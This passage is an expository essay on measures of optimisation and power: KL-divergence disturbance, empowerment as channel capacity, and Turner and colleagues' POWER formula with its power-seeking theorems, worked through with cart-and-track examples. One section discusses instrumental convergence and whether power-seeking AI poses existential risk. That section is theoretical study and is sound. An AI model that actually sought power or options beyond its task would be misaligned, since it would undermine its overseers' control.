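By the theorem, the measure is just expected utility on a different scale, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped for a new quantity comparable to information. The theorem doesn't rule out an interesting choice of unit, since the unit can depend in complicated ways on the default distribution and the utilities. But it makes finding one less likely, and is a reason to consider giving up one of the requirements.

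### The least disturbance that would have done as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the requirement about averages. His measure uses disturbance, which is how much an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. The agent's score is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. An agent that makes large changes for a tiny improvement gets credit only for the change that the improvement required.

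Garrabrant's proposal measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a default distribution p and another distribution q, this is

D(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It equals the average number of bits wasted per outcome when outcomes that follow p are recorded with a code designed for q. Suppose it matters only whether the cart ends up in the good or the bad half of the track, and the two are equally likely by default. An agent that raises the chance of the good half to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores 2.33 bits. An agent that makes the good half certain scores infinitely many bits, because q then gives probability 0 to the bad half, which is possible under p.

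When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance needed to return expected utility to its default level. This measure satisfies the other five requirements on a finite outcome space. It gives the same score for any two sets of utilities that rank all gambles the same way, so the choice of units and zero point doesn't matter.

This measure can fail completely when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the track is endless, utility is distance in metres, and the cart stops after 1 metre on average by default. An agent raises the average to 11 metres. Its score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution, measured by KL divergence, that gives an average at least as high. We can keep 99.9% of the default distribution and move the remaining 0.1% of the probability to a stopping point 10,001 metres away. The new average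 is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,001 = 11 metres. Each default outcome keeps at least 99.9% of its probability, so the KL divergence is at most log₂(1/0.999), which is less than 0.0015 bits.

Moving one millionth of the probability to a point about 10,000 kilometres away achieves the same average with a disturbance of less than 0.0000015 bits. We can always move less probability to a more distant point, so there is no smallest disturbance, but the disturbances approach 0. A gain of a million metres needs no larger disturbance if we choose a more distant point. Every agent that achieves a finite gain therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that achieves nothing. The measure fails in this way whenever utility has no upper limit and default expected utility is finite.

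We could reverse the two distributions, so that the divergence becomes D(q‖p). Moving probability to places where p has very little then adds a lot to the divergence, which can prevent the collapse if the default probability of large distances falls quickly enough. If the default distribution is exponential with an average of 1 metre, raising the average to 11 metres requires a divergence of at least about 11 bits.

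But suppose the default chance of going beyond t metres is 1/t², for every t of 1 or more. The default average is then 2 metres. We can raise it by 10 metres by taking about five millionths of the probability from the whole distribution and spreading it over distances beyond a million metres, in the same proportions as the default. The reversed divergence is then about 0.0001 bits, and a threshold above a million metres makes it even smaller. Reversing the divergence therefore works only for some default distributions.

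### Bounded utility as a repair

If utility has an upper and a lower limit, we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Raising average utility by G then requires moving at least G of the probability from some outcomes to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, implies that the disturbance is at least about 2.9 × G² bits. A gain of 0.25, for example, requires a disturbance of at least 0.18 bits, however many outcomes there are.

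On the one-metre track, utility measured in metres is already bounded. If the default stopping point is equally likely to be anywhere on the track, an agent that raises the average from 50 to 75 centimetres scores about 0.59 bits. But the repair requires a real upper limit to the agent's preferences, and some utility functions lack an upper or lower limit. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a forecaster whose utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best value is 0, but there is no worst value, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to 0. We therefore can't rescale these utilities to run from 0 to 1. Garrabrant's measure still gives positive scores for gains if the default expected utility is finite, because the collapse comes from a missing upper limit.

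If we impose a limit on an agent that has none, for example by treating every distance beyond some point as equally good, we change the agent's preferences between gambles and so measure its success at a different goal.

The limit affects the score even when the cart never comes near it. Suppose we extend the one-metre track to a kilometre, but neither the default launcher nor the agent ever sends the cart beyond the first metre. The agent still raises the average from 50 to 75 centimetres. But we can now match that gain by moving about 0.025% of the probability to the far end of the new track, so the agent's score falls from 0.59 bits to less than 0.0004. We could restore the original score by excluding stopping points that no available launcher can reach. We would first have to decide which launchers count as available.

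## Empowerment: how many distinguishable results an agent can bring about

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of power that requires neither the agent's preferences nor a default distribution. It treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the agent's later observations as the output. The agent's power is the most information, in bits, that the channel can carry. With finitely many results, this is close to counting the outcomes the agent can choose. With a continuous range of results, the score is infinite unless noise makes nearby results indistinguishable.

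### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an operator presses one of two buttons to send the cart to the left or right half of the track, but faulty wiring swaps the commands in 10% of launches. Let X be the button and Y the half where the cart stops. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain we are about it before we look:

H(Y) = the sum over all results y of p(y) × log₂ [ 1 / p(y) ]

If the operator presses each button half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button the operator pressed still has some uncertainty, because the wiring may have swapped the commands. This remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

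I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here it is 0.53 bits. The quantity is symmetric, so we learn as much about the button from the result as about the result from the button.

If the operator always presses the left button, the mutual information is 0, although the wiring is the same. Channel capacity removes this dependence on the operator's habits by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce:

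C = the maximum over all distributions p(x) of I(X;Y)

Pressing the buttons equally often is best here, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. The capacity would be 0 if the wiring swapped the commands half the time. It would be 1 bit if the wiring always swapped them, because an operator who knew about the swap could still send the cart to either half.

### Actions as messages to the agent's own sensors

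In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the agent's sensor reading after the last one. They proposed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Counting actions would be a poor measure of those options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

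In a finite world without chance, the actions determine the result, so H(Y|X) is 0. The capacity is then the maximum entropy of the result, which the agent reaches by making all reachable results equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, show that this equals the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. On a track of ten cells, an agent that can reach three cells scores 1.58 bits, one that can reach all ten scores 3.32, and one whose dial is stuck scores 0.

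The earliest example was a maze in which an agent moves to one of four neighbouring squares or stays put. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but on an open grid they lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits. From a corner it can reach 21 squares, and its empowerment is 4.39 bits.

Rare accidents reduce empowerment much less than they reduce control in a Cartesian frame, where a spring that snaps once in a million launches removes all control. On the ten-cell track, such a spring lowers empowerment by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

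Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Active Inference* (2026) uses Polani's example of a footballer with the ball. The player could send the ball in many directions, but a player who wants to score and is in front of an open goal has only one option, so the player's actual influence is smaller than their potential influence.

The definition also depends on what the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment. Likewise, an agent that has a perfect launcher but can't detect where the cart stops has an empowerment of 0. This seems wrong for a measure of power over outcomes, since people can change things without learning of it. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating the outcome itself as the sensor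 reading.

### Infinite scores without noise

Suppose the launcher and sensor on the continuous track are perfect. An agent that uses ten stopping points, one in each tenth of the track, can send itself 3.32 bits. With a thousand points, it can send 9.97 bits. Each further decimal place in the stopping position adds another 3.32 bits, so the agent's empowerment is infinite. An agent that can move the cart only within one centimetre can't vary the first two decimal places, but it can still choose all the later ones, so its empowerment is also infinite.

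The formula gives the same answer. For continuous quantities, the entropy of an even spread is the logarithm of its length, which falls towards minus infinity as the length shrinks to 0. If each action determines the result exactly, H(Y|X) is minus infinity, and subtracting it gives an infinite score. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, a paper on safe robot navigation, note that this happens in every state of a deterministic continuous system. The definition is trivial in such a system because every agent that can vary its result continuously gets the same infinite score.

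Limiting the agent to finitely many actions makes the score finite but not informative. If a launcher has eight settings and each gives a different stopping point, the agent scores 3 bits whether the points are spread along the whole track or lie within a millimetre.

### Blurring the result

Real sensors and launchers are imprecise, so the standard repair is to add noise. Suppose the agent can aim at any point in a stretch of length r, and the sensor's error is equally likely to be anything up to d either way. The readings then fall within a stretch of length r + 2d, so their entropy is at most log₂(r + 2d). Once we know where the agent aimed, the remaining entropy is log₂(2d). Subtracting gives an upper limit on the capacity:

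C ≤ log₂ [ 1 + r/(2d) ]

When r/(2d) is a whole number, the agent can reach this limit by aiming at points 2d apart. With r = 1 metre and d = 5 centimetres, there are 11 such points, at 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 centimetres. Their blurred readings touch without overlapping, so each reading identifies the point the agent aimed at. The capacity is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel with Peak Amplitude* (2025) credits the full proof to Oettli.

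A launcher with a continuous dial is therefore no better here than one with 11 settings. The noise divides the track into distinguishable results, much as Ian Carter's grid divided space into cells, but the sensor determines the spacing.

As the error shrinks, every score grows without limit, but the gap between two agents settles down.

| Largest error d | Bits with a reach of 1 m | Bits with a reach of 1 cm | Gap |
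|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 6.66 | 1.00 | 5.66 |
| 0.5 mm | 9.97 | 3.46 | 6.51 |
| 0.05 mm | 13.29 | 6.66 | 6.63 |
| 0.005 mm | 16.61 | 9.97 | 6.64 |

For small errors, the score is close to log₂ r − log₂(2d). The second term is the same for both agents, so as the error shrinks, the difference between their scores approaches log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. We can therefore say how much more empowered one agent is than the other, even though both scores grow without bound.

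Noise alone does not keep empowerment finite if the agent's reach has no limit. On the endless track of numbered cells, an agent that can reach every cell and one that can reach only the even cells both score infinitely many bits, even if the reading is blurred. A limit on average effort makes both scores finite. If fuel restricts each agent to an average of cell 4 over many launches, the first scores 3.25 bits and the second scores 2. For continuous results, *On the Finiteness of the Capacity of Continuous Channels* (2015) proves that a limit of this kind, together with additive noise, keeps the capacity finite under very mild conditions.

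### Noise in place of a measure

Converting the sensor's readings from distance to speed doesn't change the capacity, because each distance corresponds to exactly one speed and no information is lost. So empowerment passes the relabelling test that the length of an agent's option set fails. But the noise has to be converted along with the readings. An error of up to 1 centimetre either way covers a range of about 0.05 in speed when the cart stops at 4 centimetres, but only about 0.01 when it stops at 81 centimetres. Noise that is even over distance is therefore uneven over speed, and treating it as even over speed would describe a different sensor.

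This choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. The weak spring from the first section gives speeds from 0 to 0.4, and the strong spring gives speeds from 0.8 to 1.

| Sensor | Weak spring | Strong spring |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, wrong by up to 1 cm | 3.17 bits | 4.25 bits |
| Speed, wrong by up to 0.01 | 4.39 bits | 3.46 bits |

More precise sensors would not remove the disagreement. As the errors shrink, the strong spring's lead with the distance sensor approaches 1.17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the springs' distance ranges (36/16). The weak spring's lead with the speed sensor approaches 1 bit, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their speed ranges (40/20). Each sensor's noise therefore acts as a measure, determining how the sizes of the two springs' ranges are compared.

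A general formula shows how this happens. *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022) gives an approximation for the capacity of many independent copies of a channel:

C ≈ log₂ [ (1/√(2πe)) × ∫ √I(x) dx ]

Here I(x) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the readings change when the input x changes slightly. For bell-shaped noise with a small standard deviation s(x), the square root of I(x) is approximately 1/s(x). Each short stretch of the track counts in proportion to its length divided by s(x), so a centimetre where the sensor is ten times as precise counts ten times as much.

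The best distribution of inputs in this limit is the Jeffreys prior, which Bayesian statisticians often use when they want a distribution that favours no hypothesis. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025) shows that the same distribution is best for a single, very precise experiment. The Jeffreys prior doesn't depend on how we label the inputs, so it seems to resolve Bertrand's paradox for a given experiment, though a different sensor gives a different prior.

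### Whether physical noise is a principled choice

Salge and colleagues argue that the need for noise is not a serious limitation in practice, because almost every application has noise in its motors, its sensors or the system itself. If tests show how large the errors are, a fact about the situation determines the measure, as it did for Norton's steel beam. This is a good reason to use physical noise when comparing two agents that use the same equipment.

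Empowerment is less convincing as a general account of power, because the score depends on which noise we include. A better sensor raises the agent's score even if the cart goes exactly where it did before. Precision can also outweigh reach. An agent that can move the cart only within a one-centimetre range, with errors of up to 0.05 millimetres, scores 6.66 bits, while one that can send it anywhere along the metre, with errors of up to 5 centimetres, scores 3.46. That ranking might suit precise work, but it is wrong for a task that requires moving the cart to the far end.

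Salge and colleagues say that a deterministic simulation has "no natural noise level", so the modeller has to supply one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the observations partly to keep the capacity finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead makes the score depend explicitly on a stated convention about resolution, which at least lets others check a comparison.

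### Estimating empowerment in continuous spaces

Even with a chosen noise level, the exact capacity is often hard to calculate. *Capacity of Uniform Noise Channels Under Average Input Power Constraints* (2026) says that the capacity of channels with non-Gaussian noise (noise that isn't bell-shaped) is generally "rather poorly understood". It gives an explicit formula for the capacity when the noise is evenly spread and the limit applies to the average strength of the input. The best inputs then form a continuous distribution, unlike the 11 separate aiming points that are best when the limit applies to every input.

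Researchers therefore use approximations. The simplest is to divide the results into a finite set of bins, but the edges of the bins can create differences that aren't real. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach two bins, while from 1.0 it can reach only one, although the line is the same everywhere.

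Tobias Jung and colleagues removed the bins in 2011 by sampling results of many actions and calculating how likely each result would be under the other actions. This requires a noise model, which in effect defines how far apart two results are. A faster method treats the effect of small actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian. It splits the system into independent channels and divides a fixed budget of effort among them, starting with the channel that responds most strongly. Engineers call this way of dividing the budget "water-filling". With this method, a controller that always moved towards higher empowerment swung a pendulum up and balanced it, although with other time steps and budgets the pendulum oscillated or hung at rest.

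The effort budget can also change which of two agents scores higher. Each channel contributes ½ log₂(1 + σP) bits, where σ is how strongly it responds and P is the effort it receives. Suppose one agent drives a single cart with σ = 4, and another drives two carts on separate tracks with σ = 2 each. With a total effort of 0.5, the first agent scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.58. With a total effort of 10, the first scores 2.68 and the second 3.46. Salge and colleagues found similar reversals between states of the pendulum.

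*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) keeps the linear approximation and water-filling but adds a search for the average actions around which to make the approximation. As a result, the agent carries out the same actions that determine the score.

Daubt and Redder avoid noise by keeping only the entropy of the result, whose maximum is the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach. For the cart this is log₂ r, the part of the blurred score that doesn't depend on d. In metres, the score is 0 for a reach of 1 metre and −6.64 for a reach of 1 centimetre. In centimetres, the scores are 6.64 and 0. The difference between them is the same in both units, but it would change if we measured speed instead. This method goes back to using the volume of the option set, but with an explicit choice of measure.

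Physical volume is a sensible choice for a robot that has to avoid walls. In a simulation with 100 maps, Daubt and Redder's drone reached its target in 82% of cases when they trained it with an ordinary navigation reward, and in up to 99% when they multiplied that reward by a term based on reachable volume. The experiment shows that the term is useful, but they didn't compare it with other methods designed for safety.

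### Feedback and plasticity

Klyubin and colleagues' definition assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. An agent that can respond to what it observes may have more influence, just as Garrabrant's agent had more options with its umbrella when it could see the weather. Philippe Capdepuy accounted for such responses by replacing mutual information with directed information. This measure adds up how much the actions so far help predict each new observation once the earlier observations are known.

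*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to any period of an agent's life. It also reverses the measure to define plasticity, the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations into its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. Because the agent's actions are the environment's inputs and the agent's observations are the environment's outputs, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's power to influence Bob equals Bob's capacity to be influenced by her.

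For a given agent and environment, empowerment and plasticity can't both be at their maximum over the same period. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely. Across the rooms in between, the mouse gains more control over the light and gets less new information from it.

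Their upper limit on the sum depends on the length of the period and on the numbers of possible actions and observations, which they assume are finite. If both numbers are infinite, as with exact launch speeds and exact stopping points, the limit is infinite and no longer forces a trade-off.

### Results that serve no goal

A result can be distinguishable without mattering to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues recognised this in their first paper, where an agent in darkness gains empowerment from being able to make a flash it can see, whether or not the flash is useful. In *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment over a distracting variable unrelated to the one of interest.

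*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an example in which a robot decides which of a person's actions work. The person has one of four goals and three steps to act. The robot can let the person operate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals, which allows only 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would be unable to reach any of the goals.

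The paper compares empowerment with goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Revelation cannot exceed empowerment, because the goal affects events only through the person's actions. Revelation is 0 with the switches and 2 bits with the goals available, the most possible for four equally likely goals. But revelation doesn't require success either. If an interface for two goals gives people what they want 90% of the time, and someone rewires it to swap the two results, revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the success rate falls to 0. The example assumes that people keep acting as before, though they could correct for the swap if they discovered it.

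These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, and none of the environments had been rewired. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of environments. Picking one of the 50 states at random would give agreement only 2% of the time, not the 50% implied by their comparison to a coin flip. Empowerment was therefore a fairly good guide to revelation when every distinguishable result was something a person might want.

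An analyst can exclude worthless results by choosing a sensor that ignores them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does this by selecting the parts of the world's state that the agent seeks to control. The board of switches would score 0 with a sensor that detected only the four goals, but the analyst would have to know which results might matter to the person before choosing that sensor.

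## Average success over all possible goals

We can measure an agent's power by averaging how well it could achieve each of many possible goals, so that the measure does not depend on what the agent actually wants. The ability to produce results that no goal requires adds nothing to the score. A prisoner who wants only to sit in his cell scores low, because he would fail at most other goals he might have had. The average requires a probability distribution over goals, which is hard to choose when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

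### Markov decision processes and optimal value

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. For the cart, the states might be ten cells of track and the actions might be pushes left or right. For one goal, the reward might be 1 in the last cell and 0 in the others.

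If the process never ends, the rewards may add up to infinity. Discounting prevents this by multiplying each reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, adds up to 10. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For a given goal, the optimal value V*(s) of a state s is the highest expected discounted total of rewards that any policy can achieve from s.

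### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value shows how well an agent can achieve one goal, so they average it over goals drawn from a distribution D:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average over goals R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The first factor, (1 − γ)/γ, divides by this sum, so POWER is a weighted average reward per step and stays finite as γ approaches 1.

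Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state always gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can stay or move permanently to one other state chooses the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. If the agent can visit the other state but must always come straight back, its POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because it can be in the other state at most every second step.

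Empowerment is calculated over a fixed number of steps, without such a discount. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment alternates forever as the number of steps switches between odd and even, so it never approaches a limit, although the state's POWER does. They also describe two states that have equal empowerment for every number of steps, even though only one lets the agent make an early choice and a later choice independently. That state has higher POWER when rewards are independent.

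The formula assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Since some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, the formula counts anyone who can buy a ticket as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five possible end states. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6.

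A state can have high POWER without being worth visiting for most goals. In another of their examples, one state gives access to three end states and another gives access to only two of them. The first state has more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going through it is a detour for two thirds of goals.

Turner and colleagues define the process with finitely many states and actions, and all their theorems assume this. There are still infinitely many goals, because a reward can be any number, but with n states each goal is a list of n numbers. Goals with rewards between 0 and 1 fill an n-dimensional cube, so they can be weighted evenly by volume.

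### One goal and its permutations

The choice of distribution can make POWER trivial even when there are only a few states. Suppose D contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all others. An agent already in that state has the highest possible POWER if it can stay there, even if it can never leave. For example, if the only goal were to have a cart at 37 centimetres, a cart stuck there would have maximal POWER.

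Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by comparing states across all permutations of a distribution, which swap the rewards of different states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign the values, and together they form the goal's orbit:

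| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, and this would be true for any three different values.

In the general definition, one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many permuted distributions give the first state more POWER as give the second more. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the options available from the first state contain a copy of the useful options available from the second. If a distribution gives the second state more POWER, swapping rewards between the original options and their copies produces a distribution that gives the first state more. Different distributions produce different swapped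 ones, so the distributions in an orbit that give the second state more POWER can't outnumber those that give the first more.

In the example with a single goal, the orbit contains one distribution for each state. A state the agent can never leave has maximal POWER under only one of these distributions. If rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, permuting them leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the comparison holds for that distribution itself.

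The vote compares only two states at a time. State B may rank above state A under most distributions, and state C above state B under most distributions, but these need not be the same distributions, so the full ranking may not hold under a majority of them.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to larger majorities, such as two to one in the Pac-Man example, and to agents that don't choose optimally. The results require only that changing an agent's settings can redirect its choice in the right way, so they don't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its settings.

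### Whether permutations capture "most goals"

The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that this is not what "most" normally means. A claim that is true for most distributions should have a high probability under some broad prior, a probability distribution over the distributions themselves. The vote describes only what happens within each orbit. The post suggests that defining "most" this way comes close to assuming the conclusion. Permutations can also swap the rewards of any two states, even if the states have very different places in the environment.

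Turner and colleagues partly concede the objection, noting that counting votes gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some goals may be more likely than others. For example, people who specify goals for a machine usually try to choose good ones. The theorem still shows that a distribution and all its permuted versions can never mostly favour the state with fewer options, but it doesn't establish how likely we are to meet a goal that favours that state.

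This matters for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that theorems like those of Turner and colleagues do not establish a strong enough version of this idea to show that power-seeking AI poses a major existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power useful for a wide range of goals can rank all the options an agent might face. POWER ranks every pair of states only because we have already chosen D.

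With infinitely many states, the orbits can be infinite too, and counting votes then has the same problem as counting outcomes. Among all the goals of stopping the cart at one exact point, the weak spring from the first section and the strong spring can each achieve infinitely many that the other can't, so the vote is a tie by cardinality.

### Why infinitely many dimensions have no even measure

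A natural way to define "most distributions" would be to spread probability evenly over all possible distributions. With three states, a goal is a list of three numbers, but a distribution over goals has to assign a probability to every region of a three-dimensional cube. No finite list of numbers can describe every such distribution, so the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions.

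In infinitely many dimensions, no even measure can give a positive, finite size to both a cube and a smaller cube with sides half as long. Halving a line of length 1 gives two pieces of size 1/2. Halving both sides of a square of size 1 gives four smaller squares of size 1/4, and halving every side of an n-dimensional cube of size 1 gives 2ⁿ smaller cubes of size 1/2ⁿ. In infinitely many dimensions, the smaller cube must have a size below 1/2ⁿ for every n, so its size is 0. If we instead gave the smaller cube a size of 1, the original would be infinitely large.

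The general theorem applies to infinite-dimensional spaces with a suitable notion of distance. In the ones that mathematicians usually work with, a measure that gives every set the same size as its shifted copies must give either the whole space size 0 or every ball infinite size. Any ball has room for infinitely many separate balls with a quarter of its radius, because each new dimension offers another direction in which to place one. These smaller balls are shifted copies of one another, so they all have the same size. If the large ball has a finite size, each smaller ball must therefore have size 0. An endless list of these smaller balls covers the whole space, so it has size 0 too.

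Parts of an infinite-dimensional unit cube can have positive size. If we choose every coordinate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the cube has size 1, and the part where the first coordinate is below 1/2 has size 1/2. A comment under the forum post uses repeated halving to conclude that no part can have positive size. The cubes with sides half as long do each have size 0, but there are as many of them as there are points on a line, so their sizes need not add up to 0.

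This method doesn't give an even spread over distributions, because the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1 and so can't be independent. The result also depends on how finely we divide the goals. Suppose we divide them into two halves and spread our prior evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 for the first half. There is then a 20% chance that the first half's probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If we instead divide the goals into four equal parts, and spread our prior evenly over all lists of four probabilities that add up to 1, that chance rises to about 30%. With 100 parts it is about 96%. Dividing the goals more finely therefore puts more of the prior on distributions that are nearly even.

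### Two priors over distributions

The forum post first proves that, for any two states in a finite process, the set of distributions that give the first state no more POWER than the second is measurable, so any prior gives this set a probability. The proof uses the fact that the optimal value for a goal is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards, which makes it a measurable function of the goal. POWER is an average of such functions, and comparing two such averages always gives a measurable set under the standard definition of events in a space of distributions.

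The post then tries two priors. The first produces only distributions that put all the probability on a single goal, drawn from an even spread. The chance that one state has more POWER than another is therefore the share of goals for which that state is better, and this share still depends on the even spread.

The second prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions around a chosen centre. The post uses the even spread over goals as the centre. The random distributions average out to that even spread, so the choice of centre largely determines the result. Each random distribution also puts all its probability on a list of separate goals, which excludes continuous distributions, including the even spread itself. The post concludes that both priors make the even spread "too central" and leave out too many distributions.

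Even a better prior over distributions would not help us calculate an average score, because we would still need a single distribution over goals. POWER is already an average over goals, so averaging it over many distributions gives the same result as combining them into one distribution and calculating POWER once. We could still use the prior to find how often one state scores higher than another.

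The post's author still hopes that the structure of rewards could make the space smaller. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and we could treat these as one goal. In a deliberately extreme example, two functions on the range from 0 to 1 count as equivalent if they have the same value at 0. Each class of functions then corresponds to a single number, so the infinite-dimensional space is reduced to a line. It is hard to find an equivalence that shrinks the space this much without discarding goals that matter.

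### Independent goals and infinitely many end states

We can avoid priors over distributions by choosing one distribution over goals from the start. The simplest choice gives every outcome an independent value, spread evenly from 0 to 1. This works well when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose an agent can move at once to any of k end states and stay there. The chance that all k values are below t is tᵏ, so the best value averages

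1 − ∫₀¹ tᵏ dt = k/(k + 1)

An agent with one end state scores 1/2, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with a thousand scores 0.999.

An agent that can choose from infinitely many end states scores 1. Each end state has a one in a thousand chance of being worth more than 0.999, so among infinitely many independent ones, some are certain to be. The same reasoning works for any value below 1. An agent that can stop the cart anywhere on the track therefore scores 1, and so does one that can't move it beyond the first millimetre. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of a state can't exceed the average reward of the best state anywhere. With infinitely many independent rewards, that limit is 1, so both agents have the highest possible score.

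Removing the upper limit on rewards doesn't help. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, an agent with k end states scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. This sum grows without limit, so every agent with infinitely many end states scores infinity.

Discounting can restore some differences if distant states take longer to reach. On an endless track where the cart moves one cell per step, an agent that discounts heavily may do better by settling for a good cell nearby. But as γ approaches 1, delay reduces the value of a reward less and less, and the score approaches 1 again.

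We could also compare how far each agent's average success falls short of 1 on a finite grid. With 1,000 cells of equal length, an agent that can reach all of them falls short by 1/1001, and one that can reach half of them falls short by 1/501. The ratio approaches 2 as the cells shrink, because the first agent can reach twice the length. If we space the cells evenly by launch speed instead, the ratio is about 1.41. The comparison therefore still depends on the choice of measure.

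The agent's score also depends on how much detail the states include. Suppose an agent's buttons no longer move its dial, but each state includes a record of which buttons the agent has pressed. Every sequence of presses then leads to a different state with its own independent reward. The agent can score as highly as one whose buttons work, because some goals assign high reward to a particular record of useless presses.

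### Goals that vary smoothly

Independent values are a strange way to describe what people want from a cart, because stopping at 50 centimetres could be nearly perfect while stopping very slightly further along is nearly worthless. If nearby outcomes have similar values, a short range of stopping points no longer contains an excellent outcome for every goal.

Suppose each goal is a target point g, spread evenly along the one-metre track, and the agent loses the distance between the target and the cart. An agent that can stop the cart anywhere from 0 to a loses nothing when the target is within reach. When the target is further away, it stops at a and loses g − a. Its average loss is

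∫ₐ¹ (g − a) dg = (1 − a)²/2

The average loss is 0 for an agent with the whole track, 12.5 centimetres for one with the first half, and about 49 centimetres for one with only the first centimetre. The last column below shows 1 minus the average loss in metres. The middle column uses a cruder kind of similarity, in which points in the same 10-centimetre block have the same value but different blocks have independent values.

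| Where the agent can stop the cart | Independent value at each point | One value per 10 cm block | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| First half | 1 | 0.83 | 0.875 |
| First centimetre | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Only at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only at halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The block size affects the scores. With 1-centimetre blocks, the first two agents would score 0.99 and 0.98, so the distribution has to specify how quickly goals vary from place to place.

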